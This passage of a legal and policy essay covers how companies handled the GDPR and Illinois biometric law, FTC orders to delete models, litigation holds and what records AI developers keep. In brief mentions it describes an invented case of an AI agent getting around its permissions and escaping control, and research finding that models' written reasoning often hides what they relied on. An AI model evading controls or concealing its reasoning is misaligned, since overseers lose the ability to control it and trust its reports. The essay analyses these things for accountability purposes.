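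Superfund's four classes of liable parties translate fairly well to AI agents. One company may have trained the model, another may run it, a third may have built a product on it and a fourth may have set it to work. Joint and several liability would ensure that someone paid, but it could also leave a small software firm with the bill for a large developer's mistake, much as Alcan complained of paying for other companies' waste. Superfund worked partly because many of the companies, or their successors, still existed to pay. Google and Meta may well be around in 2050, but a start-up that released one model may not.

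Congress could attach the buyers' defence to land because each sale is a natural time to ask questions. Buying access to an AI model, or buying a company that makes one, offers a similar opportunity. If the law protected customers that had asked for a developer's test results before using a model, customers would start to ask, and developers would need results to show them. The 2002 reform suggests that the protection should still apply when the results are bad, provided the customer acts on them. Otherwise customers would have an incentive to avoid questions that might reveal problems.

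AI developers can probably act before a rule takes effect more easily than the landowners could. A forest owner had to sell young timber at a lower price, whereas a developer only has to bring a release forward by a few weeks or let old logs expire. If the law exempts legacy models, a developer gains by releasing before the cut-off date, just as landowners gained by building before the habitat map became final. If it covers anyone who still operates a model, as Illinois's disclosure duty appears to, an early release gains much less. Announcing a retention rule long before it takes effect gives developers time to delete their logs, unless the rule also requires them to keep any logs that exist on the day of the announcement.

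## What did companies do while privacy rules were uncertain or on their way?

The European Union gave companies two years' notice of its main privacy law. It adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 27 April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. The law covers companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including companies with no office there. The largest fines are €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is more. The maximum under the UK's earlier law was £500,000.

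The GDPR applied only from 25 May 2018 onward, but it covered data that companies already held, because storing data counts as using it. Under the law's preamble, companies were to bring existing uses into line by that date. Consent that people had given earlier remained valid only if it met the new standard, which rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Companies also had to be able to prove that they had consent. For example, a shop that had collected email addresses since 2005 through a form with a pre-ticked box could no longer rely on that consent. A shop whose customers had ticked the box themselves would have had a similar problem if it had kept no record of who did.

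### Two years to prepare

Some companies deleted customer data. In June 2017 the British pub chain J D Wetherspoon erased its entire customer email list, and it told *Wired* that holding less customer information meant less risk. Hackers had taken the details of more than 650,000 of its customers in 2015, so the coming privacy law may not have been the main reason for the deletion.

Other companies emailed the people on their lists to ask whether they could keep contacting them. Honda's European car business sent 289,790 such emails, believing that this would help it comply with data protection law. The UK regulator fined it £13,000 in March 2017 because the emails counted as marketing and Honda could not show that the recipients had agreed to receive any. The airline Flybe was fined £70,000 for sending 3.3 million emails to people who had already opted out of marketing emails.

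Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from agreements with its Irish company to agreements with its US company. The Irish agreements would have brought those users under the GDPR. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere.

A few companies withdrew services. Uber Entertainment, a small game studio, closed its online game *Super Monday Night Combat* two days before the rules took effect, saying that rewriting it to comply would cost too much. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers on the day the rules took effect.

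The GDPR also requires most sizeable companies to keep a register of what personal data they use, why they use it, who receives it and, where possible, when they plan to delete it. Many first had to find out what data they held. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, three and a half years after the EU published the regulation. They found that 85% of the developers complained of administrative burdens and 36% said they did not know the regulation's details well enough.

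Most of the preparation seems to have come late. Google searches for "GDPR" and comments about it on developer forums peaked in the quarter when the law took effect. Martin Degeling and colleagues tracked 6,579 popular websites in the EU for *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019) and found that most sites with a privacy policy updated it close to the law's start date. By the end of May 2018, 62% of the sites displayed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points since January.

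### Apps that left and apps that never came

Janßen and colleagues also measured entry to and exit from the market, using quarterly records of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They expected the GDPR to affect entry earlier than exit. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it, and the GDPR raised that cost and reduced that revenue. Because a new app earns its money over the following years, an announced law can deter developers from launching before it applies. An existing app loses nothing until the law's start date, so its developer has no reason to withdraw it early.

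The data mostly fit this prediction:

- **Before the start date**, launches had already begun to fall from about 200,000 a quarter, on Apple's App Store as well as on Google's. By late 2018 they had halved on both.
- **At the start date**, withdrawals jumped. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been disappearing from the Play Store up to autumn 2017. In the second quarter of 2018 the figure was 600,000.

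Over the year around the start date, 1.4 million apps disappeared, some 1.1 million more than usual.

The weak point in this evidence is the lack of a comparison group. If the GDPR caused the withdrawals, apps from outside Europe should have been less affected, yet 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared within a year, against 38% to 50% in six countries that included India, Japan and Russia. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone with European users, or something else may have driven apps out at the same time. Google removed 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its own rules, although the paper argues that Google's campaigns came too early or too late to explain the jump. There is better evidence for the GDPR's effect in the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location. Of these, 30% left within three months of the GDPR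 taking effect, compared with 16% of apps that asked for none. The GDPR probably caused many of the withdrawals, but some of the 1.1 million apps may well have left for other reasons.

In the survey, one developer in seven said it had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said it had finished an app but chosen not to launch it. One respondent had removed several small apps because of "the uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, who might have reported more withdrawals and unlaunched apps.

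The withdrawn apps accounted for only about 3% of use, and the apps that were never launched mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the 47% fall in new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so they abandoned good ideas along with bad ones. The paper estimates from this that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any value they put on privacy.

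Other studies measured data collection after the GDPR took effect. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites, and compared sites in EU countries with sites elsewhere. The number of visitors the company could observe fell by 12.5%. The remaining visitors were easier to follow over time, probably because people who used to delete their cookies now refused them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, across more than 27,000 websites, the average number of outside technology suppliers per site fell by 15% in the first week, then returned to its old level by the end of 2018.

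The drop in stored data lasted longer. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud-computing provider's records and found that, two years after the start date, European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones. The figure covers all kinds of data and does not show whether companies deleted old files or collected fewer new ones.

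### The Illinois law that became expensive late

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a fingerprint-payment company's bankruptcy raised fears that its customers' fingerprints would be sold. The law requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting a fingerprint or face scan, say why and for how long, get a written release, and publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for up to $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

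Complying would usually have taken an employer little more than a form and a published schedule. But hardly anyone sued before 2015, and many companies did not comply. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had workers scan a fingerprint to see their pay slips but did not ask one manager, Latrina Cothron, for consent until 2018, ten years after the law passed.

Facebook paid the first very large settlement. It began matching faces in users' photos around 2011 to suggest whom to tag, and Illinois users sued in 2015. In 2019 the state's supreme court held, in a case against the amusement park company Six Flags, that people could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. A year later Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, then raised the sum to $650 million after the judge questioned whether that was enough. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each, well below the $1,000 the statute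 specifies.

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court's ruling in Cothron's own case greatly increased the possible damages. The court held by four votes to three that a claim arises each time a company scans a finger, not only the first time. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability", noted that judges need not award the full amount, and left the problem to the legislature.

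In August 2024 the legislature responded with an amendment. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's fingerprint by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover once. At $5,000 each, 9,500 workers could claim at most $47.5 million for the collection of their prints. But the amendment did not say whether it covered lawsuits already filed.

Three federal trial judges decided that the BIPA amendment did not apply retroactively. One of them had first ruled the other way and then withdrawn the decision, according to *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026). Reginald Clay, who said the railway Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times, could claim $7.5 million under the old reading of the law but only $5,000 under the amendment. At the appeal hearing, one judge said that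 "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

When an amendment doesn't say whether it covers pending cases, Illinois courts apply it to them if it is procedural, which includes changes to remedies. If it is substantive, they apply it only to later conduct. Clay and the other plaintiffs argued that the BIPA amendment was substantive because it turned thousands of violations into one. On 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court for the region disagreed. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* that the court ruled this way because the legislature had amended the section on damages but not the section on what companies must do. The court also reasoned that nobody had been entitled to a fixed sum, since judges could already award less.

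This differs from the federal approach in *Landgraf*, where the Supreme Court treated new damages for old conduct as a change in substance. The Illinois ruling also reduces what companies owe for past violations. State courts may still decide differently. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appeals court had yet addressed the issue, and state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

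Claims can still be large even when each person can recover only once. In *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, Young (2026) reports that the same appeals court refused to hear Apple's challenge to a class action, which can now go ahead. The $32.5bn equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

A company that read the 2008 law when it passed could have known its duties, but it had no way to estimate what violating them would cost. Over eighteen years, the potential liability rose from almost nothing to an amount that could have bankrupted White Castle, then fell to one the company could pay. The chain settled in 2024 for $9.4 million.

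### Products that Illinois did not get

Some companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo there, and it explains on its support page that the dog analyses faces to tell people apart and that the state regulates face scans. Google left out Illinois and Texas in 2018 when it launched a feature that matched selfies with faces in famous paintings, and it does not offer face recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois. Amazon left out both states and Portland, Oregon, when it added face recognition to its Ring doorbells in 2025.

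In May 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, switched off some camera filters in Illinois and Texas. It denied that the filters used face recognition and said it wanted to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation". This is Meta's stated motive, though any company has an interest in calling lawsuits against it meritless.

A signed release is not always enough. The owner of a doorbell camera can sign one, but the camera also scans the faces of the courier and the neighbour's children, who have not. A company that cannot get consent from everyone its product scans can redesign the product, withhold it or accept the risk.

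### Facebook's billion templates

On 2 November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion users' templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise them. More than a third of its daily users had opted in. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Jerome Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice-president for AI, cited growing public concern and wrote that regulators were "still in the process of providing a clear set of rules". Given this uncertainty, he thought it appropriate to limit the technology to narrow uses such as unlocking an account. He also acknowledged that blind users would no longer hear the names of friends in photos.

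Facebook's statement does not mention the $650 million settlement that a judge had approved about eight months earlier. It also does not explain why unclear rules were a reason for deletion in 2021, given that Facebook had run the system for a decade under rules that were no clearer. Illinois law, at least, had been fairly clear since 2008. Lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but the statement does not show that they did. The privacy group EPIC, which had opposed the system for ten years, also wanted clearer rules, along with a regulator to enforce them.

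Facebook deleted the templates but kept DeepFace, the software that had produced them, *The New York Times* reported at the time. The company could therefore return to face recognition when conditions improved, and in October 2024 Meta began testing the technology against scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. The first tests excluded the EU, Britain, South Korea, Illinois and Texas.

Meta still faced liability for what it had collected before the deletion. Texas sued in February 2022 under a 2009 biometric law that the state had never before enforced in court, and Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion.

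### Orders to delete models

Facebook chose what to delete, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered other companies to delete models as well as data. In an early example from 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gathered Facebook users' data under false pretences, to delete the algorithms derived from that data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

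The best-documented case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added face recognition and switched it on for every mobile user. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it began asking for consent in May 2018, the month the GDPR started to apply, but only in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Those three states were the only ones in the US with biometric privacy laws. The complaint gives no reason for this choice, but the laws very likely influenced it.

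The company also used its customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, later sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It combined millions of their faces with public images in four sets of training data, and the rules for leaving people out kept changing:

- In the autumn of 2017 it excluded nobody because of where they lived.
- In April 2018 it left out anyone who appeared to live in the US or the EU.
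- In June 2018 it left out only people in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington.
- In August 2019 it used only people who had turned face recognition on.

Everalbum's region-by-region compliance with biometric laws led to trouble with the FTC. From July 2018, a help page told all users that by turning on face recognition they were giving permission to use it. But until April 2019, users in places without biometric laws, such as New York, had no switch, so the statement was false for them. The FTC treated this as deception, along with the company's failure to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

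The settlement, announced in January 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever users, and to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* let the company keep material it needed as evidence in litigation if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the order as an "important course correction". According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, he contrasted it with settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept what they had built with the data.

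Two later orders also required companies to delete algorithms, but for other kinds of wrongdoing. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million because its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. It also had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The chain had used it to spot suspected shoplifters and, according to the FTC, had wrongly flagged customers thousands of times. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that held them to do the same. The FTC objected mainly to careless use, so good records about the images would not have prevented the models' deletion.

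A company can lose models even when nobody accuses it of wrongdoing. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, although its privacy policy did not allow this. The companies had no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limit on what Clarifai could do with the photos. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai had to trace the effects of a twelve-year-old transfer, and it did not say how long the models had been in use.

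### Less data, better records

Companies are best protected when they collect less personal data from the start. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a suit over Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking because the scans stay on the user's phone. Samsung won for a similar reason when a federal appeals court found that users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Deleting data later protects a company less. It reduces what hackers can steal and stops new violations, but Meta still had to pay Texas, and Paravision still had to settle an Illinois class action over the Ever photos in 2021, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

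Records of where data came from can limit how many models a developer has to delete. Suppose a developer has six models and learns that a supplier obtained three million of its training images unlawfully. Its records show that models 2 and 5 used the images and that model 6 began as a copy of model 5. It deletes those three and can swear that the others are unaffected. Without the records, it has to delete all six or sign a statement that it cannot support. If each model cost $10 million to train, deleting the three unaffected models would cost it $30 million.

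Such records protect only models that were not trained on the disputed data. Everalbum's order also covered the August 2019 model, even though every user in its training set had turned face recognition on, because the FTC included models trained on the app's user data regardless of consent. Being able to list other sources helped the company afterwards. As Paravision, it told the FTC in a later compliance report that the technology it sells is trained exclusively on images from a list of sources that begins with public datasets.

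A company can often delete the images and keep a short note of their source, date, licence and the models trained on them. Consent is harder to document without personal data. Honda, for example, could have proved that its customers had agreed only by keeping a list of those who had.

An AI agent's logs are harder still to manage, because the same file may hold a customer's private documents and the only record of what the agent did with them. Under the GDPR, companies must not keep personal data longer than they need it, but a prosecutor or an injured customer may later ask for the whole file. A developer can remove names and documents and keep the list of commands, but it must do so before it knows which details a court will want.

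## What do AI developers record, keep and delete?

A court or regulator might want at least eight kinds of record from a frontier developer, including an agent's logs. These records differ a good deal in what they can prove and what they cost to keep.

| Record | What a later investigator could learn | What it costs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data origins: the source, date and licence of each dataset | Whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, and which models it trained on them | Almost nothing for an index; the datasets are bulky and full of personal data |
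| Training-run logs: settings, results, engineers' comments | What the developer changed, when it noticed a problem, whether it cut a stage short | Little storage and few personal details, but many trade secrets |
| Saved model versions | How the model in use on a given day behaves, because an expert can test it again | A few terabytes each and costly hardware to run them; thieves may want every copy |
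| Safety-test transcripts | What the developer had seen before release | Little storage, but some contain instructions for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Written model reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | Little storage; it repeats any personal details the user supplied |
| User conversations | How the model treated one customer, and how often it treated others the same way | Thousands of terabytes a year, and the greatest loss of privacy |
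| Logs of internal AI agents | Which commands an agent ran, through whose account, and who had approved them | Modest storage, but the logs hold passwords, source code and colleagues' data |
| Staff messages | Who knew of a danger, who objected, why managers went ahead | Little storage, large legal bills for reading them, and less privacy for staff |

The cost of storage rarely stops AI developers from keeping records. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If a message and its reply take up five kilobytes, a year of them fills about 4,600 terabytes. At typical list prices for cloud storage, storing that much costs about $105,000 a month if staff can search it immediately, or $5,000 a month in a slow archive. Pictures and uploaded files could make the bill ten times larger, but it would still not be a large expense for OpenAI.

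Keeping chats puts users' privacy at risk, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and divorces. Developers' published policies on keeping records vary with the purpose of keeping them. In August 2025 Anthropic extended how long it keeps consumers' chats from thirty days to five years if the user lets it train on them. It said this would give it better models and better detection of misuse. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, citing research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possible interests of the models themselves among its reasons. Anthropic did not give future lawsuits as a reason in either announcement.

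Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning with care, even though it looks like the most revealing record. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models quiz questions with a hint to the answer and checked whether those that used the hint admitted it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, though both models are now old. A log in which an agent plans to get around a control is still strong evidence, but the absence of such a plan proves little.

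### What the AI laws make developers keep

No AI law makes a frontier developer keep all eight kinds of record. The retention periods now in force or scheduled mostly cover finished documents:

| Law | What the company must keep | How long | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation of design, training and testing, which a developer based outside the EU must leave with a representative there | 10 years after the model goes on the market | August 2025 (August 2027 for legacy models) |
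| EU Code of Practice | Model documentation, including superseded versions, and detailed descriptions of safety evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | Logs that the system generates automatically | At least 6 months | December 2027 at the earliest |
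| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer blacked out of its published documents | 5 years | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | 5 years | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The full text of each yearly audit report | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years | January 2028 |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of meeting the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

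The Code comes closest to requiring raw test records. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcript that materially shaped their view of the risk. The AI Office can then ask for more samples. In the invented case from the first section, the transcripts of the two times the agent got around its permissions would probably count as material. A signatory that let its transcripts expire after ninety days could not meet a later request.

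The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test results until five years after a model's deployment ended, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Later amendments replaced most of that text with California's wording and dropped this requirement.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that all three states make frontier developers report certain safety incidents, but none specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's systems in 2028. The developer reports this to Illinois within the required 72 hours and lets its logs expire after ninety days, as usual. When the state asks six months later how the agent obtained the password it used, the developer can't answer, even though it has met its reporting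 duty.

Other safety rules close this gap. An American airline that reports an accident must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records until investigators take or release them. Signatories of the EU Code must analyse the root cause of a serious incident, describe the chain of events and keep that documentation for five years. However, this duty covers what the developer writes about the incident more clearly than it covers the raw logs.

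### When deleting a log breaks the law

General US law fills part of the gap, because an incident serious enough to report will often make a lawsuit or investigation likely. The company must then preserve everything relevant to that dispute and suspend automatic deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a company has lost electronic records. The judge works through four questions:

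1. Did the duty to preserve already apply when the records disappeared?
2. Did the company fail to take reasonable steps to keep them?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace them?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the company intend to deprive it of the evidence?

If the answer to the first three is yes and the loss did harm, the judge can order measures to repair it, such as letting the plaintiff tell the jury about the deletion. The harshest responses require intent, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With intent, the judge may instruct jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the company.

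The third question works unusually well for AI because a developer that has saved the right version of a model, with its instructions and tools, can rerun a lost test. Two hundred reruns would give a better estimate of how often the agent gets around its permissions than the original four days of testing did. But they would not show what the engineers saw in December 2026, which is what a plaintiff alleging negligence most needs to know.

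In 2008, when Google faced antitrust scrutiny and several lawsuits, executives told employees in a confidential memo to think twice before writing to one another about "hot topics". The company also changed its chat tool to delete messages after a day, *The New York Times* reported in 2024. When the games company Epic sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google left employees to decide which chats to save. Judge James Donato concluded in 2023 that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. Epic won the case. The memo is direct evidence that a company that is now a leading AI developer changed its record-keeping because of legal risk, although that risk was not about AI safety.

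Destroying records can also be a crime. Congress passed 18 U.S.C. § 1519 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. Anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, or any other matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, faces up to twenty years in prison. The statute also covers destruction in "contemplation" of such a matter, so the investigation need not have begun. David Kernell, a student who broke into the politician Sarah Palin's email account in 2008, wiped files from his computer before the FBI contacted him. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction under § 1519 in 2012.

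Routine deletion is different. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's own conviction under an older statute because the trial judge had not required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court said that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that telling staff to follow a valid policy is not normally wrongful.

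The developer in the invented case could delete its test logs in several ways, with different results:

- **The timer runs as usual.** The developer set ninety days for all such logs in 2024, and nobody has complained or threatened to sue. It may let them go.
- **It expects a law.** In February 2027 a committee takes up a bill that would require developers to keep test logs, and the developer cuts its retention period to thirty days so that it will hold less when the bill passes. No particular lawsuit is in prospect, so the duty to preserve probably does not apply. Section 1519 probably does not either, because a bill is not an investigation and the developer is not trying to obstruct one. No court appears to have decided such a case.
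- **It expects an investigator.** An executive writes that the logs must go before the Justice Department asks for them. The logs and the timing are the same, but now the message is evidence of intent to obstruct a federal matter, and § 1519 could apply before any prosecutor has called.
- **It knows of a victim.** An engineer realises that the machine the agent copied files from belonged to another company. A lawsuit is now foreseeable and the copying may be a federal computer crime. Deleting the log would be dangerous even though the other company knows nothing.

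A company that deletes logs because it expects a new law, but not a lawsuit, is probably within its rights. Its explanation will still matter if a dispute arises. A plaintiff in 2029 could ask why the company cut its retention period from ninety days to thirty, and would be able to obtain managers' messages about the change through discovery.

Few of the largest developers can still say that they don't expect a particular legal case. The complaint in the San Francisco suit alleges that the five defendants cannot control their agents, so the defendants very probably have a duty to preserve tests in which agents escaped control. A smaller company that nobody has sued has more freedom to delete records.

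### What lawyers can keep out of court

Legal privilege does not protect the facts behind a bad finding, though companies sometimes hope that involving a lawyer will keep the finding out of evidence. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had confidentially told their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer asks the legal department whether the developer must report what an AI agent did, the question is privileged, but the log of the agent's actions is not. A plaintiff can also ask the engineer under oath what happened.

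Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering discussion does not make it privileged. A company can lose the privilege by showing a document to outsiders, and the privilege never covers communications meant to further a crime or fraud. US law separately protects documents a company prepares because of litigation, but a court can order their release if the other side badly needs them and has no other source.

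A data breach case shows how courts might treat a developer's investigation of an AI incident. A hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, and the bank's outside lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to hand it over, because Mandiant already had a contract for this kind of work and the bank would have wanted a similar report without any lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with some fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. A developer whose safety framework promises an investigation after every incident would find it hard to argue that it investigated only because of litigation.

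From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give auditors all the material reasonably necessary to check that they followed their own frameworks. Developers may insist that auditors read it on the premises, and the auditors will not judge whether the models are safe. But a developer that kept no record of following its framework will have trouble showing that it did. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could help regulators find a developer's weaknesses and become evidence in lawsuits. It still advises developers to keep consistent records of their evaluations, safety tests, risk assessments and responses to incidents, and to review the role of legal privilege before the audits begin.

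### What copyright lawsuits brought out

Copyright cases have given outsiders their best view so far of what developers keep. These cases concern training data and user conversations, but the same discovery rules apply to records of safety tests.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan handled them together. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles, and they feared that users who had prompted it to do so would delete those conversations. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within thirty days of the user deleting it.

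On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, and its chief operating officer called the publishers' demand sweeping and unnecessary. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI told users that it would hold the deleted chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The order did not cover business customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI never stored their conversations.

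The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion but had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving conversations from accounts that the publishers had identified.

The next dispute was over how many conversations the publishers could read. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI removed identifying details but proposed to hand over only the conversations that matched search terms, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that users were protected well enough because OpenAI had removed identifying details, the sample was a small share of all logs, and a court order restricted who could see it. Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026.

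Another dispute concerned data that OpenAI had already deleted. In 2018, its employees downloaded two large sets of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. The company deleted both in 2022, before it released ChatGPT and before any author had sued. It later told the court that it deleted them because it had stopped using them. When authors suing the company asked for internal messages about the deletion, OpenAI argued that its reasons were privileged. Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI could not give a reason and then shield it from scrutiny, and ordered it to hand over messages with its in-house lawyers. OpenAI said it would appeal.

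The authors wanted the messages because the deletion alone does not show motive, and motive affects the damages. US copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A message in which staff worried that the books were illegal would help prove wilfulness, while one showing that they were clearing out unused files would not.

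Anthropic kept more than seven million pirated copies of books, even after deciding not to train on them again. Three authors sued it in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from the pirated copies was not. The evidence included Anthropic's internal emails about how it acquired those copies.

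Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Statutory damages would have ranged from $360 million, at the minimum of $750 a book, to $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. VandeHei and Allen note that music publishers and news organisations now want payment too, and that AI makes it easier for their lawyers to search what developers have kept.

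Keeping the pirated files increased Anthropic's liability, and deleting such files did not end OpenAI's dispute. A developer that discovers unlawful copies in its training data has good reason to delete them. Before doing so, it would be wise to add its reason to its record of where the copies came from and which models used them. If a lawsuit is already likely, it needs the other side's agreement or a judge's permission before deleting them.

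### What prosecutors will ask to see

The Justice Department's guidance of 3 December 2026, a memorandum from Attorney General Todd Blanche to all US attorneys, pushes companies to keep more records. It adds to the Department's handbook on judging companies' compliance programmes. The handbook has covered AI since September 2024, when the Department told prosecutors to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology and how far humans were involved, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024).

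Robinson counts six principles in the new memo and illustrates them with an agent that reprices a supplier's contract overnight, emails the supplier and books the order while no employee touches a key. If the deal later leads to an investigation, a company should be able to show several things:

- **Authority:** what it allowed the agent to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls matched the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not by themselves prove that a programme works.
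- **Events:** what happened, in enough detail for independent staff to reconstruct the agent's actions, including steps that ran through other companies' systems.
- **Preservation:** whether it can secure the evidence once an investigation begins.

Smalley adds that companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track risks and how managers learn of incidents. Most of this advice concerns logs of internal agents, which the state frontier laws do not require anyone to keep.

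The memo's treatment of zero data retention could matter most to ordinary businesses. In 2025 the arrangement kept some companies' conversations out of the preservation order against OpenAI. A company will find it easier to justify the arrangement to prosecutors if it kept other evidence. A hospital that uses it to protect patients' records and keeps its own list of the agent's actions should be able to do so, but a trading firm that uses it for an agent with access to clients' money and keeps nothing probably won't. Robinson thinks it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that chose short retention to comply with privacy law.

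The Department can revise the memo at any time, and weak controls do not by themselves prove criminal intent under most statutes. The memo also applies only when a company is already under investigation, so a company that thinks an investigation is unlikely has little reason to change its settings. The memo is two days old, so nobody knows yet whether companies will respond.

### Do companies document more because they expect rules?

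The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI products. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers often found that teams kept no record of work on fairness, transparency and similar goals. More recent studies describe standard documents, specialist staff and internal databases of user-reported failures. At some companies, good documentation now counts in employees' performance reviews.

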